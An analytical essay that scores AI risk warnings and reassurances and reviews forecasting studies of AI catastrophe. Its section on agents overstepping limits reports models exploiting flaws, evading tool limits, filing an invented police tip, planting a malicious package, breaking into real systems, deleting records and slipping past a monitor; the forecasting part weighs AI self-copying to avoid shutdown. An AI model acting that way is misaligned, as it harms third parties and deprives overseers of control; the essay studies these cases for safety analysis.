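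The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" does not predict a catastrophe. Its most alarming lines are questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", which can't be true or false. It also includes the claim that AI with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks", but gives no date or probability.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" made two claims that can be checked. It said that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", which has held up well. It also said that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems that labs were racing to build. That is too sweeping, since developers control their models most of the time, but later events supported the part about prediction. In September 2026 Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour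 as serious as its models' break-ins that year.

Nobody can score the central recommendation, a pause, because we can't see what it would have achieved. The signatories also didn't commit to a level of risk. One person could sign because they put the chance of disaster at 1%, and another because they put it at 50%.

Some reassurances are just as hard to score. In *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, Magid (2024) lists alarms from Socrates's complaint about writing to the year 2000 computer bug, and says doomsday scenarios are nothing new. He grants that generative AI has risks but makes no prediction about them, so no event could prove him wrong either.

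### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 is probably the most common example people use to accuse AI companies of crying wolf. OpenAI announced this text-writing program in February 2019 but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, mass-produce abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). The company was "not sure" that withholding the full version was "the right decision today", and it knew that others could rebuild the model.

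The Next Web described "a slew of reports" about an AI "so dangerous it couldn't be released", but OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 doesn't call the model too dangerous to release. It says the model could cause harm, and the public heard something closer to a claim that it would.

OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 that was 8% of the full model's size, MIT Technology Review reported. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell had asked people how credible they found the text GPT-2 wrote. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the August version's 6.72. Another group had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

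That finding is weak evidence about the full model, which became public on the same day. It is somewhat better evidence about the August version, which was nearly as convincing and had been available for over two months. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as the models' writing became more reliable. In May 2024 it announced that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its newer models for tasks such as writing posts and comments. None seemed to have gained much of an audience. People did misuse language models in the ways OpenAI had imagined, but mostly five years later and with better models.

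The calm reaction to GPT-2 in 2019 has a mixed record too. Howard, a founder of the teaching group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics who worked on language had responded mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract publicity. They may have been right about the need to withhold it, but "nothing special" was a poor judgment of a direct ancestor of ChatGPT.

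People still disagree about what the episode proves. In July 2026, the computer scientist John Thickstun cited it in *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* as a reason to distrust OpenAI's account of an agent that had hacked another company. He argued that when a company calls its product dangerous, investors hear that it is powerful. In 2025, Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" in a new account of it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

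Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the announcement, has since been more critical of his own side. He warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify policy in the present, because governments rarely give back the powers they gain, in a passage republished by the programmer Simon Willison. He still supports the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor what AI can do and how it affects society. He is right to treat monitoring differently, because a warning that some harm could happen is usually enough to justify measuring it, while a ban needs some estimate of how likely the harm is.

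### Misinformation in elections

In January 2024, at the start of a year in which billions of people could vote, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Its *Global Risks Report* said they "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments", and gave AI as one reason.

Before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, a political consultant sent out phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told voters to stay at home. The calls went to between 5,000 and 25,000 people. Biden won by more than 50,000 votes, so he would have won even if every call had kept one of his supporters from voting. In October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election a few days before polling day. She still won, with 63% of the vote.

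Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related and political misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. They thought people could have made content similar to the other half cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-made falsehoods had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, but said this was mainly because there was so little data on how such material affects voters.

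The Turing Institute's caveat matters most in close races, where an effect too small to detect could change the result. But anyone who predicted in early 2024 that AI fakes would swing that year's major elections has no confirmed case to cite.

Romania's presidential election is the hardest case to classify. In December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. Online manipulation therefore contributed to a serious harm, the cancellation of a national election. But the main allegations concerned networks of accounts and undeclared payments, both of which predate generative AI. Counting Romania as a success for the warning about AI would mean broadening that warning, after seeing the result, to cover online manipulation in general.

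In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). That change shows the company's priorities but isn't evidence about how disinformation affects voters. The version of the worry with a deadline at the end of 2028 remains open.

### Jobs for young workers

Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He said "could", but he gave numbers and a time frame, so by May 2030 people will be able to check whether anything like it happened.

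The early evidence supports a weaker claim than Amodei's. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, does not present this as the collapse that Amodei described.

A gap of 19% can appear even when fewer than 19% of the jobs have disappeared. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people. If the less exposed group grows to 110 and the more exposed group shrinks to 89, the gap is 19%, although the more exposed group has lost only 11 jobs. The two groups may also have differed in ways other than their exposure to AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, and many of their junior jobs are highly exposed to AI.

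Researchers can partly separate these explanations by looking at other countries. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, as we would expect if AI were a cause. It found no discernible fall in total employment, perhaps because companies had recruited fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. AI is unlikely to explain the fall in those jobs.

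As of December 2026, AI has probably reduced job openings for some young people, though researchers still dispute by how much. Amodei's larger claim is unresolved. It would look much stronger if the gap kept widening while the economy grew, and weaker if hiring in the exposed jobs recovered while companies kept adopting AI.

### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. The company said the model "demonstrates a leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This was mostly a claim about the present, so it is easier to score than a warning about what AI could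 do in the future.

Sceptics objected that outsiders couldn't examine the model. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one reaction that it "smells overhyped", because Anthropic had not made clear the test conditions or how much people had helped the model.

Britain's AI Security Institute soon provided outside evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

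The fullest review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (likely range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic was therefore right to claim a leap in exploiting flaws.

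Its claim about finding flaws is harder to judge. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. The extra searching could have raised the count even if the models were no better at finding flaws than last year's.

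Curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, was a more demanding test. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

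In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin reexamined his own alarm about the model. He had presented a video about it a few days after the announcement, and when critics called the video exaggerated, he put himself at "50/50" on whether they were right. Few people who give warnings publicly reassess them, and more should.

It is unclear whether an unrestricted release of Mythos Preview would have caused great damage. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched it on several tests and that the launch of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. That would be useful evidence if the two models were equally capable, but Epoch AI found that some of those tests had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others were too easy to show a difference between them. Better evidence will come when people can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview without the developer's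 safeguards.

### Agents that overstep their limits

In 2016 Amodei, Paul Christiano and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which warned that "unintended and harmful behavior" might emerge from poorly designed AI systems. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. For years the best evidence for this kind of warning came from games and staged experiments. Anthropic, for example, found that leading models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage in a set of invented scenarios. A sceptic could reasonably answer that the researchers had designed the scenarios to lead to that result.

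The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) involved real websites. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers the best-known case. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it told Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

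The wording of the model's instructions affects how this incident is scored. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on those instructions, which told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The incident is therefore a weak example of disobedience, but it is clearly misbehaviour, because the model invented a witness who claimed to have seen someone matching a description that the page didn't contain. Anthropic told the police about the tip almost twelve weeks later, and they found it in their records, marked as spam. Outsiders have thus confirmed that the incident happened and that it did little harm.

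The break-ins of 2026 were more serious. Anthropic described four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

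How often do models do this? The answer depends on what we divide by.

| What Anthropic examined | Result |
|---|---|
| **About 481 million records of model activity of many kinds** | 7 runs with an attack, or 1 in 69 million |
| **About 141,000 hacking exercises that might have had internet access** | 6 runs with an attack, or 1 in 23,500 |
| **A simulation that recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident** | Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time; two newer models did so about 30% of the time |

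People can quote the top row to reassure the public or the bottom row to alarm it. In most of the 481 million records, the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if it had one. The simulation is a better test of that, but few users will ever create those conditions, and the newer models did harm only after writing that they believed they were in a simulation.

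Anthropic also offered a reassurance that it later had to withdraw. On 30 July it said the three incidents then known were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned and has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to investigate independently.

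The same assessment found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden evidence or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The warning from 2016 has come true, but these incidents don't confirm the further fear that an AI system will resist correction to pursue its own aims.

### How far the five warnings reach

| Warning | AI became capable of it | It happened | Large harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
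| **People will misuse language models like GPT-2** | Yes, especially later models | Yes, mostly with later models | None known from the campaigns OpenAI stopped |
| **AI fakes will disrupt elections** | Yes | Yes | No confirmed change of result |
| **AI will take entry-level jobs** | Partly | Probably, in some occupations | Not on the scale Amodei described; open until 2030 |
| **Mythos Preview is a leap in hacking** | Yes for exploiting flaws, unclear for finding them | A later Mythos model broke into real systems during a test | Unresolved, because Anthropic restricted the model |
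| **AI agents will do harm that nobody intended** | Yes | Yes | Real but limited damage |

The warnings were most accurate about capability and least accurate about large harm. This is partly a matter of timing, since a system must have a capability before it can do damage with it. But forecasters shouldn't assume that the "yes" answers will lead to a catastrophe. Elections had convincing fakes for two years without a confirmed change of result, which suggests that it is difficult to change a result with a fake, even a convincing one.

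For loss of control, the record supports only some of the steps written out earlier. Tests and monitoring did miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Some systems have gained access that nobody meant to give them. The record contains much less evidence of a system that pursues lasting goals of its own, and none of one that people could not stop. Someone who had stayed calm because they trusted monitoring should have become more worried in 2026.

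### Reassurances about what AI could not do

A simple tally of warnings and reassurances would favour the people who warn. Once AI does something, "AI could do this" is proved right and "AI will never do this" is proved wrong. Until then, both usually remain open. To compare the two sides fairly, we need claims with dates or at least with tests.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no system trained only on text, not even a future "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about two years, chatbots were answering questions about this example correctly. Some may have been trained on discussions of it, but they could also handle new versions.

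In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard test commissioned by Epoch AI, and said he thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". The best models could then solve fewer than 2% of the set. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter. Experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

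Benchmarks can give false comfort when readers assume that low scores will stay low. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%, which was reasonable evidence that AI was nowhere near replacing freelancers at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

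Other sceptical claims have not yet been refuted. In May 2022 Marcus made a testable prediction, listing five things he thought AI would be unable to do in 2029, and offered to bet $100,000 that it would not manage three of them. The five were following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. His prediction about proofs looks doubtful after 2026. The one about code looks safer, because Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, well short of reliable, on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's changes.

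These are well-known examples, not a random sample, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. Some predictions of fast progress have also failed. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but five years later hospitals still needed radiologists.

The failed reassurances undermine one common reason for staying calm, that dangerous abilities must be decades away because today's systems can't do some particular thing. Other reasons remain. Solving a famous equation does not show that a machine wants anything, and better research by machines could make AI safer. In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked out methods for reducing ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models, and the best of these methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. That result counts against the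 record of anyone who had argued that AI could never help solve the alignment problem.

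## Finding out what forecasters disagree about

People can study the same record of warnings and reassurances about AI and still give estimates of the risk of catastrophe that differ more than a hundredfold. Arguing longer might bring their estimates closer. If it doesn't, they can at least look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the mind of someone in the dispute.

### The 2022 tournament

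The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Over four stages, they went from forecasting alone to debating in teams that mixed the two groups. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute designed the tournament to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. No prize can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so money could do little to encourage accuracy on the questions that mattered most.

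*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI specialists** | 12% | 3% |
| **Superforecasters** | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The specialists thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so disagreement about the near future could not explain most of the gap.

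### What both groups got wrong about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI's scores on well-known tests, and AI did better than either group expected. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
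|---|---|---|
| **AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems** | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| **AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects** | 25% | 7.2% |
| **AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts** | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| **Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, specialists gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. That is some reason to trust specialists more about the speed of AI progress. But specialists also expected more from green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists on green technology were not the same people as the specialists on AI, but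 the result suggests that some of the AI specialists' success came from expecting technology in general to move fast.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than if they had assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. That assumption therefore worked well on most subjects but badly on AI.

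The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was related to their views of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. A policymaker therefore can't use short-term accuracy to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates. However, few of the short-term questions were about AI, and accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy over the next 75. The next batch of answers is due in 2030.

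### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worry, while others thought the specialists had spent too long among people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

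They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 worried participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the worried group.

The sceptics questioned AI risk experts and read a series of essays making the case for concern. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, in which both had to summarise the other's view and suggest possible cruxes. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, while the median worried participant put in 31.

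The forecasters estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worried group** | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| **Sceptics** | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even the small change in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned that fewer human-like species than they had thought died out after *Homo sapiens* appeared.

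Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, sceptics and worried participants produced much the same lists. But some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

### The cruxes they found

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how a "yes" would change their estimate of the risk. The table gives medians for five questions, all with a deadline of about 2030. Because each figure is a separate median, the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent.

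| Question | Worried: chance of yes | Worried: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown in the wild** | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| **Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk** | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| **The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more** | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
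| **AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems** | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| **The US economy grows by at least 4% a year** | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Answering the question about evaluators, such as the organisation METR, was expected to narrow the disagreement most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair of forecasters called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined forecasts give a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points. The best crux anyone found would thus remove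 about one point, or 5% of the disagreement, mainly because Yael would lower her forecast if evaluators did not find the abilities.

The AI break-ins of 2026 don't settle this question. Models gained access to other people's systems, but the answer is "yes" only if they can also copy themselves and avoid being switched off.

OpenAI settled the mathematics question in September 2026 by publishing its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. By their own forecasts, neither group should change its mind much, though the worried group expected to become slightly less worried. These were ten-minute forecasts, and participants might react differently to the real event. Still, anyone who cites AI's mathematical results as proof that catastrophe is near or that AI is harmless is relying on evidence that neither group thought very informative.

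For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' median forecast would not move if leading alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat people they trust changing their minds as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it makes such questions poor cruxes between groups that don't trust each other's reasoning.

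Participants also disagreed about how a year of more than 15% world economic growth before 2070 would affect the risk. Ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

### Whether fear or complacency explains the gap

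People who fear a technology because it is new should struggle to name evidence that would calm them, but the worried group did so easily. If experts they trusted agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the group's median estimate would drop from 25% to 2%. Several had also become less worried when governments began to act. Most knew AI well, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely cause of their worry, though nobody ran the tests that could rule it out. The organisers chose people who could explain their views clearly, so we can learn little from these results about the average person who fears AI.

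The sceptics do not seem complacent either. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, compared with 88% for the worried group. Their estimate of the chance that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by 2030 was twice the worried group's. Some sceptics called a 1% risk of catastrophe high.

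The two groups differed mainly about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar total probabilities, 40% and 30% respectively, for a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The worried group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

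If the sceptics have a bias, it is probably the assumption that the world changes slowly. That assumption had just led superforecasters to underestimate AI test scores. But a machine can pass tests years before anyone lets it run a power station, so the assumption may still hold for everything that has to happen after the tests.

The groups also started from opposite defaults. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. A worried participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi does the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each list has three items, each with a 70% chance. The sceptic gets a 34% chance of extinction and Teshi gets 66%, though both did the arithmetic correctly. To settle which list to use, they would have to argue about what happens if nobody does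 anything special, which is a question about AI rather than anyone's temperament.

### Surveys and the expert panel

Twenty-two people are too few to represent their fields. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a much larger survey of AI researchers, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 answers show how much wording matters. One group of researchers estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

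The 2024 survey that Alexander cites also found widespread concern. Critics writing in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connect these surveys to the effective altruism movement and say that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. This objection concerns how people use the results, not whether the researchers' estimates are too high, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such distraction.

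The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came less than a year after that survey closed.

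The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that in 2026 the panel repeated a question from its first survey for the first time, on AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions can show how people actually respond to new evidence, which fixes a weakness of the adversarial collaboration, where people had to guess how they would react to future events. The worried participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet several lowered them within weeks because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

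### Whether such probabilities are any use

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can use physics to estimate the risk from an asteroid. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases or settled theory to work from, so they can rely only on personal judgment.

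A good record on other questions can't show that this judgment is sound. Scoring barely distinguishes between small probabilities, so a forecaster can have an excellent record and still be very wrong about rare disasters. A common score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one person says 1%, another says 0.01%, and the event doesn't occur. Their scores differ by about 0.0001, although one thought the event a hundred times as likely. Saying 60% instead of 70% about an event that does occur worsens the score by 0.07, about 700 times as much.

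Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, rather than someone's hunch. They prefer policies that build resilience and don't depend on a precise estimate.

The adversarial collaboration gives them more evidence. Participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. The worried group's median estimate was 37% after ten minutes' thought. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate before they considered the disasters.

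But the sceptics' 0.12% is no easier to verify than the worried group's 20%, and an official who ignores the risk is acting as though the low figure were right. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision makers already rely on unstated forecasts, so it helps to write the numbers down where others can see them.

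CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* proposes reporting a range of probabilities. Its example is a die with a star on one face and possibly on up to three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Giving only the lower figure would hide the uncertainty about the other faces. Similarly, an official could say how much of the estimated AI risk is based on observation and how high the estimate could go if the disputed arguments are right.

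Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no law should depend on whether the chance of extinction is 3% or 0.38%, but their objection doesn't support the claim that the chance is negligible.

### Normal technology or rapid takeoff

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They think safety concerns will slow AI's use in important work, perhaps for decades, and that people can keep control of it even without solving alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a very different future, and its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that take over AI research, speed it up and soon far exceed human abilities.

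*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, disputes the claims that AI must spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. It also rejects labelling some risks "speculative" and giving them low priority. The group has a point, because every danger is speculative until it first happens. But officials have limited time and need some way to decide which untested dangers deserve it.

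In November 2025 members of both teams published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that outsiders should audit AI companies. They also wanted governments to be able to track AI development and to prevent companies from letting AI improve itself unmonitored. They thought AI would affect the economy at least as much as the internet did, even if AI still failed at some routine tasks in 2029.

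Both teams accept that a machine able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they disagree about whether it will. Both also expected AI to master most existing tests before long, so high scores can't show who is right. The evidence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor if AI did most of the work of AI research and progress didn't accelerate, and the AI Futures Project if hospitals, banks and governments handed important decisions to AI within a few years of its being able to make them.

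Agreeing on such tests is harder than it looks. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. Rosenberg and colleagues ran into this problem with questions about AI resisting shutdown. A worried person may picture a machine defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a contrived lab demonstration that only technically meets the definition. They can give different answers even if they would react the same way to the same event.

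### Finding a crux in a new dispute

Two people who disagree about a risk can look for cruxes in an afternoon:

1. Write down the claim in dispute, with a date, and each person's probability for it.
2. Choose an event that will happen or not within a few years, and agree on who will judge. Avoid a judge whom only one side trusts.
3. Ask each person how likely a "yes" is, and what their probability for the main claim would be after one.
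4. Work out what each person's probability must be after a "no".
5. Calculate how far each person expects to move, and drop any question that moves nobody.

The fourth step needs no extra judgment, because today's probability has to be the average of the two possible future ones:

risk if no = (risk now − chance of yes × risk if yes) / (1 − chance of yes)

A negative result means that the answers contradict each other. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of a "yes" at 20% can't also say that a "yes" would raise the risk to 10%, because a 20% chance of a 10% risk already makes the overall risk at least 2%. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, for incoherence.

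Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that people catastrophically lose control of AI by 2036, and Sam thinks the chance is 1%. They consider three events that could happen by the end of 2028. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | Person | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An AI copies itself to outside computers to avoid shutdown** | Ruth | 40% | 16% | 6% | 4.8 points |
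| | Sam | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.9 points |
| **Leading alignment researchers halve their estimates** | Ruth | 20% | 4% | 11.5% | 2.4 points |
| | Sam | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| **AI proves another famous theorem** | Ruth | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| | Sam | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0 |

For the first event, Ruth's estimate has a 40% chance of rising 6 points and a 60% chance of falling 4. It would therefore move by an average of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4, or 4.8 points, in either direction. They should drop the theorem, even though it would be exciting. The researchers' views matter only to Ruth, so those views could help her think but wouldn't do much to settle the argument.

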